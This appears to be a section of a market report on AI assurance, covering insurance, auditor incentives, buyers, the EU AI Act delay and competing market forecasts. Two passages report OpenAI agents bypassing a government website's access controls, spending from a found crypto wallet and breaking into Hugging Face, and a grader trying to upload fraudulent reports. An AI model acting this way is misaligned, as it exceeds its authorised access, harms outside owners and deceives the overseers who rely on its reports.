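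Companies that use the same AI model can all have losses at once, a problem that better data on individual companies would not solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 20 a year, costing $100 million, and more than 30 in about one year in a hundred. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $5 billion in about one year in fifty. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. Real customers will fall between these cases, because even companies with the same model give their agents different permissions.

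Cyber insurance gives some idea of how the AI insurance market may develop. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD, credits cyber insurers with improving security by asking detailed questions and charging customers with good safeguards less. But a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. Cyber insurance became a large business anyway, so growing sales of AI insurance would be weak evidence that AI is becoming safer.

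CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American aviation uses for safety reports. This would help with the 2% if companies reported their failures and somebody also counted how many companies used similar systems without trouble.

### Weak assessments

Insurers and customers who rely on an audit need a reason to trust the auditor. The UK government wrote in its September 2025 roadmap that the quality of what British assurance companies sold was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers. Standards for AI were still developing, so it was often unclear what an assessor should test against.

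Assessors also struggled to find staff. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, the industry that uses the system and the system's effects on society. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance companies relied on in-house training because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

Even a skilled auditor needs access to the system. With only the vendor's documents, an auditor could confirm that the vendor has a rule against changing bank details without approval, but not that the agent follows it. Some assessments also require the training data or the model's internals. Some vendors have not kept the records an auditor would need, and vendors worry about revealing trade secrets. One way to help protect those secrets is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where outsiders can test a model without taking a copy. AISI, Anthropic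 and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

The UK government also warned that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. More than 38% of the tools the study reviewed mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic. The measures concern fairness and explanations of a model's decisions, and the problem was often their use outside their original purpose. For example, a rule of thumb designed for hiring might give a misleading answer about medical treatment.

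VentureBeat reported that the study covered 18 tools, so the 38% must mean seven of them. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 64%. Governments and international bodies had published or listed most of the tools, which included questionnaires and written guidance. The study is a good reason to check the measures in any governance product, but it does not show that 38% of what startups sell is harmful.

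### Certifying people, processes or firms

To improve the quality of AI assurance, the UK government considered certifying people with the right skills, certifying processes such as a method for auditing bias, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two.

Certifying a process would let customers compare audits more easily. But many standards were new, and assessors often combined several methods to suit the customer. A certificate could also suggest agreement on best practice where there was none, and discourage assessors from improving their methods. Security certification under an older scheme, the Common Criteria, took six months to a year on average, a delay that would be hard on small companies.

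Accrediting firms would give customers a familiar mark of quality, but assurance companies do such different work that general requirements would be hard to write. UKAS was already piloting a narrower form of accreditation, for organisations that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001.

Certifying people is more flexible because they can move between methods as the technology changes. The government still thought it was too early to make AI assurance a regulated profession like law. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills needed, and suggested that AI auditors could be the first to get certificates. This addresses the shortage of skills, but a qualified auditor can't examine a model that the vendor refuses to share, so the government also promised to map what information assessors need.

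A year later, much of this was still in progress. *One year on* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that a consortium led by BCS was working on the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs. BCS had earlier called for a register of AI assurance professionals, which gives it relevant experience, but as a professional body it could also gain members from such a register.

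The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with applications due to open in spring 2026. In September, techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". By then, the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to support the fund's aims, including making measurements easier to compare. The fund is roughly the size of AIUC's first funding round, so it could pay for useful prototypes but not for a national system of assessment.

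### When the assessed company pays the assessor

The company being assessed usually pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an assessor charges $50,000 a year and expects to keep a client for another four years. Failing the client could cost it $200,000 in future fees. If leniency had a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh that loss on average.

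AIUC has more conflicts of interest than most, as Zeltser explains. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The vendor being certified chooses the auditor that reviews its documents. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

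AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, because they also sell the insurance. This gives AIUC a financial incentive to be strict that an ordinary auditor does not have. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. ElevenLabs said that "leading insurers" had underwritten its cover, so other companies probably carry at least some of the risk. The incentive also does not extend to harms outside the policy or losses above its limit.

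Dave Garland, an investor Fathom interviewed, asks about any validation, "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?" The answer is often unclear because the industry has no shared definition of an independent assessor. Fathom supports independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies, separate from the AI industry, that would test whether AI systems meet outcomes set by government. Bills to establish them have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut. CSIS also wants governments to license such organisations.

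A licence would make leniency riskier, since an assessor that lost its licence would lose all its clients. But if vendors could still choose among licensed assessors, they would have reason to look for a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessor, or by having a second assessor repeat a sample of the tests.

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that technology companies helped to found. Its *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends ways to establish "justified trust" in assessors, better access to AI systems, and both internal and external checks. Internal teams know the system better and find problems earlier, while outsiders have less reason to hide them. The recommendations are sensible, but they do not specify who should choose and pay the outsiders.

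In a later report, Partnership on AI considers how to increase demand for outside assessments. It proposes that insurers charge assessed companies lower premiums. This would benefit Armilla, for which Wahl (2026) summarises the report in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*. The report also discusses a California bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if an independent panel had approved their models. Partnership on AI doubts that such protection would share the risk fairly while evaluation methods are still immature. It could also worsen the conflict of interest, because a developer would pay far more for a lenient assessment if passing protected it from being sued.

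Garland suggests asking vendors whether they will accept the risk themselves. If a vendor says its invoice agent is safe but refuses to pay for the agent's mistakes, the manufacturer has good reason to doubt the claim. A small vendor could promise to cover a $5 million loss and then go bankrupt, so the manufacturer should also ask to see the vendor's insurance policy.

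## Who buys AI assurance, and what makes them pay?

Frontier labs, governments and companies that use AI all buy AI assurance. Companies that use AI are by far the most numerous buyers, and their growing use of it seems to drive their spending more than publicised incidents do. Laws and customers' demands matter too, although the EU has postponed the deadline that assurance companies were counting on most. Many security teams have to pay for new products out of budgets that are barely growing.

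### Companies that use AI

Different people in a company pay for different products. At the manufacturer with the invoice agent, the chief information security officer (CISO) would probably buy the guardrail, the engineers who built the agent would choose an evaluation tool, and the compliance team would pay for an audit. Governance software is harder to sell because companies disagree about who is in charge of AI governance.

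Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports a survey of 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) by IANS, which sells security research, and the recruiter Artico Search. The executive most often accountable for AI governance was the CISO at companies with revenue below $1 billion (26%), the chief information officer at those between $1 billion and $10 billion (38%), and a chief AI officer or head of AI at larger ones (22%). In the largest group, the chief information officer followed at 18%, a gap of only about three companies, since 73 of the CISOs worked at companies that large. In each size group, 15% to 19% of CISOs said that no single executive was accountable. A startup selling to a company without an accountable executive may find that several people are interested but none of them can approve the purchase.

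Many companies buy AI assurance, but demand varies by sector. In 2024, DSIT found that specialist assurance firms sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already pay for checks on risky products. Selling to many companies protects suppliers, because a supplier with 200 equal-sized customers loses only 0.5% of its revenue when one leaves.

DSIT's research also provides a baseline for what buyers knew and wanted two years ago. Of the 1,347 business leaders surveyed, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing British rules, and 35% were familiar with red-teaming. A separate economic analysis suggested that most buyers mainly wanted to protect their reputation. Such buyers will pay to stop a chatbot insulting customers but may care less about faults outsiders are unlikely to notice, such as a slight bias in shortlisting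 job applicants.

### Frontier labs

The market for testing frontier models has perhaps ten important customers. Alice says it already works with eight of the ten leading labs, so it has little room to grow by adding more. A supplier with equal revenue from each of eight labs would lose an eighth of it if one left.

A lab can pay for outside work from more than one budget. Its safety and security researchers probably pay for tests of dangerous behaviour, while the teams trying to make a model popular pay for services such as Arena's. Those teams may well have more to spend, because a better model brings in customers directly.

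Labs also compete with the companies that sell them assurance. DSIT found that AI developers were both key buyers of assurance and the largest group of suppliers, probably because they can see how their own models work. A lab with the staff and access to test its own model needs a particular reason to pay an outsider to do it.

### Governments

Governments buy assurance for their own AI systems, and their approaches vary even within one country. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed British officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a report from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. They found that intelligence agencies had adopted AI before there was much of an assurance market, so the agencies built their own tests and reviews. The agencies still do most of this work themselves and buy outside tools only for specialised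 tasks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, gives away some of its software, including Bailo, which stores models with their documentation.

The armed forces depend more on suppliers because they lack technical staff and secure computing. Several interviewees called outside assurance "critical" to defence. Budget holders across the Ministry of Defence each control part of the money and develop their own approaches, with help from specially appointed AI officers. Police forces also vary, but they have experience of buying routine tests. The police outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Startups may therefore do police work as subcontractors rather than selling to the police directly.

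These buyers have strong reasons to pay, because an error could kill somebody or cause a miscarriage of justice, and officials often cannot check a vendor's claims without help. But police forces cannot describe secret work to the whole market, so they tend to return to a few companies that have already passed security checks. Procurement is also slow, and one interviewee warned that buying models the way the government buys tanks would produce "one model a decade". Short contracts make it risky for a startup to develop a product for these buyers.

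Defence budgets for AI are growing quickly. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a £900 million framework under which 26 suppliers provide AI to help the army make decisions. *The harness, not the model*, by the defence company Thales, puts British defence spending on AI and autonomy at £380 million a year, rising to £1.3 billion by the end of the decade. This money is for AI itself, but if an amount equal to 2% of that annual spending went to outside assurance, the assurance market would grow from £7.6 million to £26 million a year, enough to support a few small companies. American startups may get little of it, because in March 2026 the British government directed departments to prioritise British suppliers of AI.

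Governments also fund the industry without being its customers. Britain is spending £10.5 million on the Centre for AI Measurement, according to *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026). Better measurement should improve the products assurance companies sell, but it does not give anyone a budget to buy them.

### Incidents

An accident or attack is an obvious reason to spend money on safety, though the money may not go to AI assurance. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using software originally designed for red-teaming. AI agents search a target's systems faster and more thoroughly than people can, and at little cost. The NCSC also said that the attacks exploited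 no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Such attacks are a good reason for the manufacturer to patch an old server or replace a leaked password, but a poor reason to buy a guardrail for the invoice agent, because the attackers are not getting in through the agent. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a warning from the same month, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Most of that investment should go to ordinary cybersecurity or AI cyber defence. If the security budget is fixed, a wave of attacks could reduce spending on assurance.

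OpenAI's own incidents are closer to the problems that assurance companies work on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents doing things nobody had authorised. One agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it in June, which OpenAI discovered only in September. In both cases the model questioned in its written reasoning whether it was acting properly, so a monitor that read the reasoning as the agent worked might have alerted someone.

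OpenAI responded by strengthening its security, improving its grading of models' behaviour, monitoring more of its training and testing, and cutting models off from the live internet during both. Startups offer roughly these services, but OpenAI described the changes as its own improvements. In November, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it took on four outside assessors. The timing suggests that incidents can create work for outsiders, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for taking them on. The owners of the website and the wallet were not OpenAI's customers, so they had no contract under which to demand better testing.

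### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the law most likely to create demand, because it requires companies to keep evidence about certain uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses that include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. If the manufacturer uses AI to shortlist job applicants, it will have duties under these rules, but its invoice agent probably falls outside them. Ethisphere, which advises companies on ethics and compliance, explains that users of high-risk systems will have to keep records, notify workers and show that people oversee the systems. Governance platforms are designed to store this evidence.

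These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. By then, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the law faced delays in the appointment of national authorities and the publication of technical standards. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside products covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Some other duties still began in August 2026, including the requirement that companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

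The proposal affected spending well before it became law. In January, *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it was slowing companies' investment in compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. By June, banks were glad of the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). The slowdown is the best evidence that the AI Act had been driving purchases, since a delay would not slow spending planned for other reasons, but it does not show how large the effect was.

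A delay can seriously harm a startup even if every customer eventually buys. Suppose a governance company expected 100 new customers to start paying $50,000 a year in August 2026, but they all start in December 2027 instead. The company loses about $6.7 million in revenue and has to pay its staff for those sixteen months without it.

Ethisphere surveyed the ethics and compliance teams of 134 organisations in June and July 2026, and only 2% named regulatory uncertainty as the obstacle to using AI responsibly. They most often named inaccurate output and the exposure of confidential data. The law may still influence what companies buy, because a company that is certain of its legal duties can spend a great deal to meet them. But the answers suggest that a supplier who can reduce errors or leaks can find buyers before December 2027.

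### Contracts and procurement

Customers can ask for evidence whether or not the law requires it. The consultant Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many AI vendors outside the EU may get their first serious question about the Act in a customer's questionnaire. Customers need to justify buying or renewing the product, and their contract dates do not move when the EU changes a deadline.

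This argument rests on experience, and Sharma has an interest in vendors preparing early. But ElevenLabs and UiPath got AIUC-1 certificates that no law required, most likely to reassure customers. Insurers can make similar demands.

Saving time on customers' questionnaires would rarely justify the cost of a certificate. If a vendor answers 40 questionnaires a year and each takes ten hours at $60 an hour, the work costs $24,000. A certificate that halved the work would save $12,000, much less than the $50,000 an audit might cost. The audit becomes worthwhile if it also wins the vendor a contract with a profit of more than $38,000. Customers therefore create much stronger demand when they refuse to buy without evidence than when they only ask for it.

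Governments could have a large effect on demand for assurance because they buy so much. Karner and colleagues argue that if defence and security buyers routinely used outside assurance, AI vendors would expect requests for evidence. In 2024 DSIT planned to make a free self-assessment tool for AI management part of government procurement. That would encourage suppliers to keep better records, but they could complete the assessment without paying an assurance company. Partnership on AI recommends that governments review whether their procurement rules support the assurance industry.

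### Wider use of AI

DSIT expects demand for assurance to rise with AI adoption because companies that use more AI have more to check. In Ethisphere's survey, 91% of compliance leaders said their team's use of AI had increased over the previous six months. But only 32% monitored or audited how people used AI tools, and 5% measured AI's effects with defined metrics. Written policies were much more common, at 85%, perhaps because a policy takes little work to write.

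In Ethisphere's survey of compliance teams, most of them at large organisations, only 11% felt "very prepared" to answer questions from a regulator, an auditor or their board about AI in their work. In DSIT's earlier survey, 44% of business leaders were comfortable demonstrating compliance. The difference does not show that confidence has fallen, because the surveys asked different groups different questions. Ethisphere's survey shows more clearly that many companies start using AI long before they pay anyone to check it.

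Security chiefs say they want to spend. In a survey by Proofpoint, which sells security software, about 85% called the safe use of AI assistants and automation a top priority for the next two years, though many said they lacked support (Kitson, 2026, *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*). IANS and Artico Search found in September that AI was the leading reason for new security spending. Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that overall budgets were growing only modestly, while Muncaster (2026) calls them flat in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*.

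Even as the top priority for new security spending, AI may not get much money. If the manufacturer's security budget is $5 million and grows by 3%, it gains $150,000. Even if half of that goes to AI, $75,000 is far below Noma's listed price of $200,000 a year. The CISO would have to cancel another purchase or ask for a larger budget. Some of the new "AI" spending may also go to AI cyber defence rather than assurance.

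Gary Brickhouse, the CISO of GuidePoint, expected AI security budgets to start rising in 2027 (Alspach, 2026, *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*). GuidePoint is a security supplier, so it would benefit from the increase. Brickhouse thought that executives might first want to learn how AI could help their business and what return it would bring. Until then, many security teams were concentrating on preventing the most catastrophic outcomes.

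Companies with more money would not necessarily spend it on software either. IANS (2026) found that CISOs' confidence in handling AI depended on how well organised the company was, not on how many controls it had. IANS sells advice, so the finding suits its business, but it is consistent with the fact that many companies have nobody accountable for AI governance. Those companies might do better to put someone in charge of it before buying another product.

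Suppliers that charge by the agent or by test volume can still earn more from wider use without making a new sale.

### Building or buying

A potential buyer with the money and a good reason to spend it may still do the work itself. Frontier labs are in the best position to do so, as they have skilled researchers and full access to their own models. An outsider is most useful to a lab when it has seen attacks that the lab has not, perhaps while testing a competitor's model. An outsider can also be more credible. People in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make. A lab that wants to reassure the public therefore has a reason to hire an outsider even if its own tests are just as good.

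Companies that use AI can often get safeguards most cheaply from the business that supplies their model or computing power. A startup has to offer something that OpenAI's free moderation tool and the downloadable guardrail models lack. For example, it can apply one set of rules to models from several providers, or learn which of a customer's employees may approve a change of bank details. Customers may also pay for a filter that raises fewer false alarms, since checking them can cost far more than the software.

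AI agents now make it cheaper for companies to test their own systems. The attack software that worries the NCSC was designed for red-teaming, so a company can run similar software against its own systems. If a manufacturer's tests take half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, they cost $100,000, which is more than an outside service at $60,000. If agents reduce the work to a tenth of the engineer's time and use $15,000 of computing, the tests cost $35,000 and the manufacturer has less reason to buy the service. Suppliers can also use agents to cut their prices, but routine red-teaming will probably become less profitable to sell.

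Someone still has to check the agents that do the testing. In the hospital-data case, OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently flag the model's behaviour as a problem. On 6 October, another OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. A tester that uses the same model as the system it tests may also make the same mistakes. An outside supplier can use a different model and have people check a sample of the results. A manufacturer looking for faults to fix may be content with its own agent's report, but a customer or insurer who wants independent evidence has good reason to reject it.

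## How large is the market, and how large do forecasts say it will become?

Two research firms estimate that organisations will spend about $3 billion in 2026 on products that secure and govern AI systems. Forecasts for 2030 range from about $7 billion to $9 billion, except for Juniper's, which is $276 billion. If the latest growth rate in Gartner's figures continues, spending will reach about $20 billion in 2030.

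Gartner expects spending on securing AI to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. The research firm Dell'Oro forecasts nearly $8 billion by 2030 for the security of AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. MarketsandMarkets forecasts $11.61 billion by 2031 for AI trust, risk and security management, a category that includes governance as well as security, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031*. Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends* (2025) covers the same category. McKinsey's *The cybersecurity provider's next opportunity* gives an older and much lower forecast.

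The table compares these with Juniper's forecast and two British ones. The last column is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate at which the first figure would grow into the last.

| Publisher | Date | What it counts | First figure | Last figure | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Undated | Securing AI | $0.12 billion (about 2024) | $0.26 billion (2027) | 28% |
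| Grand View Research | April 2025 | AI trust, risk and security management | $2.8 billion (2025) | $7.4 billion (2030) | 22% |
| MarketsandMarkets | 2026 | AI trust, risk and security management | $3.1 billion (2026) | $11.6 billion (2031) | 30% |
| Dell'Oro | 2026 | Security of AI systems | Virtually zero | Nearly $8 billion (2030) | Not meaningful |
| Gartner | August 2026 | Securing AI | $2.8 billion (2026) | $7.7 billion (2028) | 65% |
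| DSIT | November 2024 | AI assurance in the UK, gross value added | £1.01 billion (2024) | £6.53 billion (2035) | 18% |
| UK government | September 2025 | AI assurance in the UK, gross value added | £1.01 billion (2024) | £18.8 billion (2035) | 30% |
| Juniper Ventures | 2024 | AI assurance technology, broadly defined | $1.6 billion (2023) | $276 billion (2030) | 109% |

At its stated growth rate, the MarketsandMarkets forecast passes $8.9 billion in 2030. GII Korea's *Global Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management Market* gives $7.7 billion for that year, so four forecasts are close together. Their figures for current spending differ much more. Dell'Oro starts from almost nothing, while MarketsandMarkets puts 2026 spending at $3.1 billion. Research firms can read each other's published figures, so their agreement about 2030 is weaker evidence than four independent estimates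 would be.

Forecasts can also be too low. McKinsey expected spending on securing AI to reach $255 million by 2027, but Gartner's figure for 2026 is eleven times that. Some of the difference must come from the firms counting different things, but the market also seems to have grown faster than McKinsey expected.

### What the estimates count

MarketsandMarkets publishes 2028 forecasts for three overlapping categories. Its growth rate for AI trust, risk and security management implies a market of about $5 billion. Its forecast for generative AI cybersecurity, which the reseller GII Korea lists, implies about $18 billion. That category combines software that protects generative AI with security software that uses it. The largest figure, $60.6 billion, is from *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity Market* (2023), which mostly concerns AI cyber defence, such as detecting threats as they happen.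 The estimates differ by a factor of about twelve depending on the category, although some of that difference may be because MarketsandMarkets made them at different times.

Gartner's figures also vary widely with what they cover. In a forecast of all AI spending, Gartner (2026) puts "AI cybersecurity" at $51.3 billion in 2026, about eighteen times its estimate for securing AI. Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* projects $60 billion for "AI security" by 2030, but its description of that market includes automation and cloud protection. A startup that sells guardrails could quote the $60 billion to investors, although most of it would probably go to other kinds of product.

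Gartner's narrower estimate is also less precise than it looks. It gives usable figures for four segments in 2026: application security ($508 million), usage control ($433 million), governance platforms ($275 million) and gateways ($251 million), which total $1.47 billion. The remaining $1.37 billion, or 48% of the estimate, is labelled "other". Gartner's announcement does not explain this category, so it could include almost any spending related to securing AI.

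Gartner describes the category as software and platforms, so it probably excludes most audit fees and insurance premiums. It also seems to exclude tools for testing product quality. The excluded businesses are still small, so leaving them out matters less. Arena and Alice, two of the larger evaluation companies, together have about $0.2 billion in annualised revenue, some of which has little to do with safety.

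### Methods of estimation

The most direct way to measure the market is to find the sellers and add up their revenue. Perspective Economics' *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis*, a study for DSIT, tried this for companies in Britain that protect AI systems. The researchers cut a list of 2,537 companies to 303, used a language model to classify what each one sold from its website, and checked a sample by hand. Of the 268 companies with readable websites, 108 protected AI systems and 147 mainly used AI for ordinary cybersecurity. Sixty-six of the 108 were active in Britain, and 14 of those specialised in protecting AI. These 14 had about £68.6 million in revenue and 277 full-time staff.

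This method has the advantage of counting companies that exist and money they have received. Its weakness is that it omits revenue from the other 52 companies, which include Microsoft and IBM, because Perspective Economics could not tell how much of their work involved protecting AI. Those companies have roughly 9,500 cybersecurity staff in Britain. If 5% of those staff worked on AI security and brought in as much revenue each as the specialists' staff, they would add almost £120 million, nearly tripling the total. A count of specialists is therefore best treated as a minimum.

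The British count gives a rough check on Gartner's estimate. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways put Britain's share of the world cybersecurity market at about 8.5%. If Britain had the same share of specialist AI security, specialist firms worldwide would have earned about $1.1 billion. Gartner's growth rate for 2026 implies that buyers spent $1.5 billion on securing AI in 2025. The two figures cover different firms and perhaps different years, but they make it more likely that the market was worth one or two billion dollars than ten or twenty.

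A second method assumes that some share of AI spending will go to assurance. Dell'Oro links its forecast to companies' spending on AI systems, which it expects to approach $400 billion in 2030. Its forecast of nearly $8 billion is about 2% of that. A 1% share would make the market about $4 billion, and a 4% share would make it about $16 billion. There is little history to show which share is most likely, because most companies have only recently given AI systems the ability to act.

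The third method projects past growth forward. It needs few assumptions but can give absurd results when a market is young. DSIT counted 84 specialist assurance companies in Britain in 2024, compared with 17 in a study the year before, and describes this as growth over two years. At that rate, Britain would have about 550,000 such companies by 2035. Spending growth also slows in Gartner's figures, from 83% in 2026 to 69% in 2027 and 61% in 2028.

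### The British figures

The £1.01 billion figure for Britain is the value added by 524 firms with about 12,600 employees. Only 84 of these firms specialise in AI assurance, and they produce £0.36 billion (36%) of the total. The other £0.65 billion comes from AI developers, diversified firms such as consultancies, and 33 companies that DSIT calls "in-house adopters". Some of this may be work that companies do on their own systems, which generates no sales for startups. The £0.36 billion figure is more useful for somebody thinking of founding an assurance company.

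DSIT also estimated that buyers might spend £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion more than suppliers' turnover. The £1.01 billion figure measures value added, which is smaller than turnover, so it would be wrong to add the two. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that firms in the AI sector as a whole added £11.8 billion of value on revenue of £23.9 billion, or 49p for each pound of revenue. If assurance firms have the same ratio, their turnover is about £2 billion and possible demand is between £3.1 billion and £7.1 billion.

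The upper end of that range, more than twice the lower end, is what buyers might spend if they understood the risks and could find good suppliers. They have not budgeted this money. A startup could reasonably treat the gap as a reason to explain its product better, but not as expected revenue.

The growth forecasts begin with a study that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. According to a report from Imperial College London, Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz wrote the study in May 2024. DSIT published it as an annex that November. According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the £6.53 billion forecast assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years and that many of its present problems remain. These problems include buyers who cannot judge quality, and benefits that go to people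 other than the buyer.

Ten months later the UK government's roadmap gave £18.8 billion for the same year, nearly three times as much. Both forecasts start from £1.01 billion in 2024 but use different scenarios. The £18.8 billion applies "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", whereas the £6.53 billion applies if many barriers persist. Both figures probably come from the same research, because the roadmap lists an economic analysis of the British market among its sources.

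Ministers have not always distinguished between the scenarios. The foreword to DSIT's 2024 report says the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although Frontier Economics expected it to reach that size with most of the barriers still in place. The roadmap's foreword gives the figure as "over £18.8 billion", while a ministerial statement on the same day says "as much as £18.8 billion" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The second wording is easier to defend because the figure already assumes that policy succeeds.

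The forecast of £18.8 billion for assurance in 2035 is 1.6 times the value added by Britain's entire AI sector in 2024. Assurance was equal to about 9% of the AI sector in 2024. If that ratio held, the AI sector would have to grow by 30% a year, to about £220 billion, for the forecast to be right. That is possible, as the sector more than doubled in 2024, but eleven years is a long time to sustain such growth. The forecast also depends on companies spending the same proportion on assurance as AI gets cheaper and more familiar.

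### Juniper's $276 billion

For Juniper's forecast to be right, the market would have to grow by about 109% a year from 2023 to 2030, more than doubling every year for seven years. The annual growth factor is the seventh root of the last figure divided by the first, (276/1.6)^(1/7), or about 2.09.

Three of those years have now passed. Juniper may not have expected the same growth every year, but assuming a constant rate allows a year-by-year comparison with Gartner's figures. Gartner's forecast stops in 2028, so the last row extends it at 61% a year, the growth rate Gartner forecasts for 2028.

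| Year | Juniper at constant growth | Gartner | Juniper's figure divided by Gartner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $14.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 5 |
| 2027 | $30 billion | $4.8 billion | 6 |
| 2028 | $63 billion | $7.7 billion | 8 |
| 2030 | $276 billion | $20 billion | 14 |

Even the $20 billion estimate is high, because growth in Gartner's figures is slowing. If the growth rate fell by another eight percentage points in each of 2029 and 2030, spending in 2030 would be about $17 billion. Spending would have to rise sixfold in 2029 and sixfold again in 2030 to get from Gartner's 2028 figure to $276 billion.

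Juniper's definition is much wider than Gartner's, so the two totals should differ. The largest extra item is AI cyber defence, which Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways include in their list of assurance technologies. Extending the MarketsandMarkets forecast for AI in cybersecurity gives about $90 billion in 2030. Stratistics MRC's *AI Cybersecurity Market Forecasts to 2034* expects $45.9 billion in 2026 and $310.4 billion in 2034, which implies about $119 billion in 2030. Adding either estimate to the extended Gartner figure gives $110 billion to $139 billion. AI cyber defence can explain 35% to 46% of the $256 billion gap.

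The remaining $137 billion to $166 billion would have to come from everything else on the list, including audits, evaluations, content moderation, watermarks, secure chips and inventions that nobody sells yet. Some of these could become large businesses. Companies may, for example, need secure hardware in every data centre. But the evaluation companies' current revenue is a tiny fraction of that total.

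A broader count of AI cyber defence would close the gap. Gartner expects its "AI cybersecurity" category to grow by 67% in 2027, to $86 billion. At that rate, it would reach about $400 billion in 2030. Most forecasts for total cybersecurity spending around then are lower than that, so either the growth will slow sharply or the category will absorb ordinary security products as their makers add AI to them.

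MarketsandMarkets put AI in cybersecurity at $22.4 billion in 2023, fourteen times Juniper's $1.6 billion for all assurance technology that year. Juniper's 2023 figure must therefore leave out most AI cyber defence. If its 2030 figure includes it, much of the apparent growth comes from a change in what Juniper counts. Otherwise, the definition explains far less of the gap with Gartner. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways repeat both figures without the assumptions that would show whether Juniper changed what it counts.

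A better argument for a large number is that the $1.6 billion starting point was too low. Britain's £1.01 billion was worth about $1.3 billion at the exchange rate Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used. If Britain had 8.5% of the world market, as it did in cybersecurity, the world total in 2024 would have been nearly $16 billion. Reaching $276 billion from there would take growth of 61% a year, the rate Gartner expects for securing AI in 2028.

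This argument depends on counting the market as DSIT does, including assurance work by AI developers and consultancies. It also assumes that Britain's share of the world market is no larger in assurance than in cybersecurity, but DSIT found the British assurance market unusually large for the country's economy. If Britain's share is larger, the world market would be smaller. Startups could also get only a small part of a $276 billion market if it consists mostly of developers checking their own models.

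Dell'Oro says that the market for platforms that protect cloud applications grew by more than 60% a year for five years and reached nearly $4 billion in 2025. If the assurance technology market grew by 60% a year from Juniper's figure of $1.6 billion in 2023, it would reach about $43 billion in 2030. That would be a remarkable success for a new kind of software, but it is less than a sixth of Juniper's forecast.

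### The comparison with cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the natural comparison for AI assurance because both reduce the risks of a technology that customers buy for other reasons, and both tend to grow as that technology spreads. According to DSIT's report, cybersecurity assurance is already worth nearly £4 billion to the British economy.

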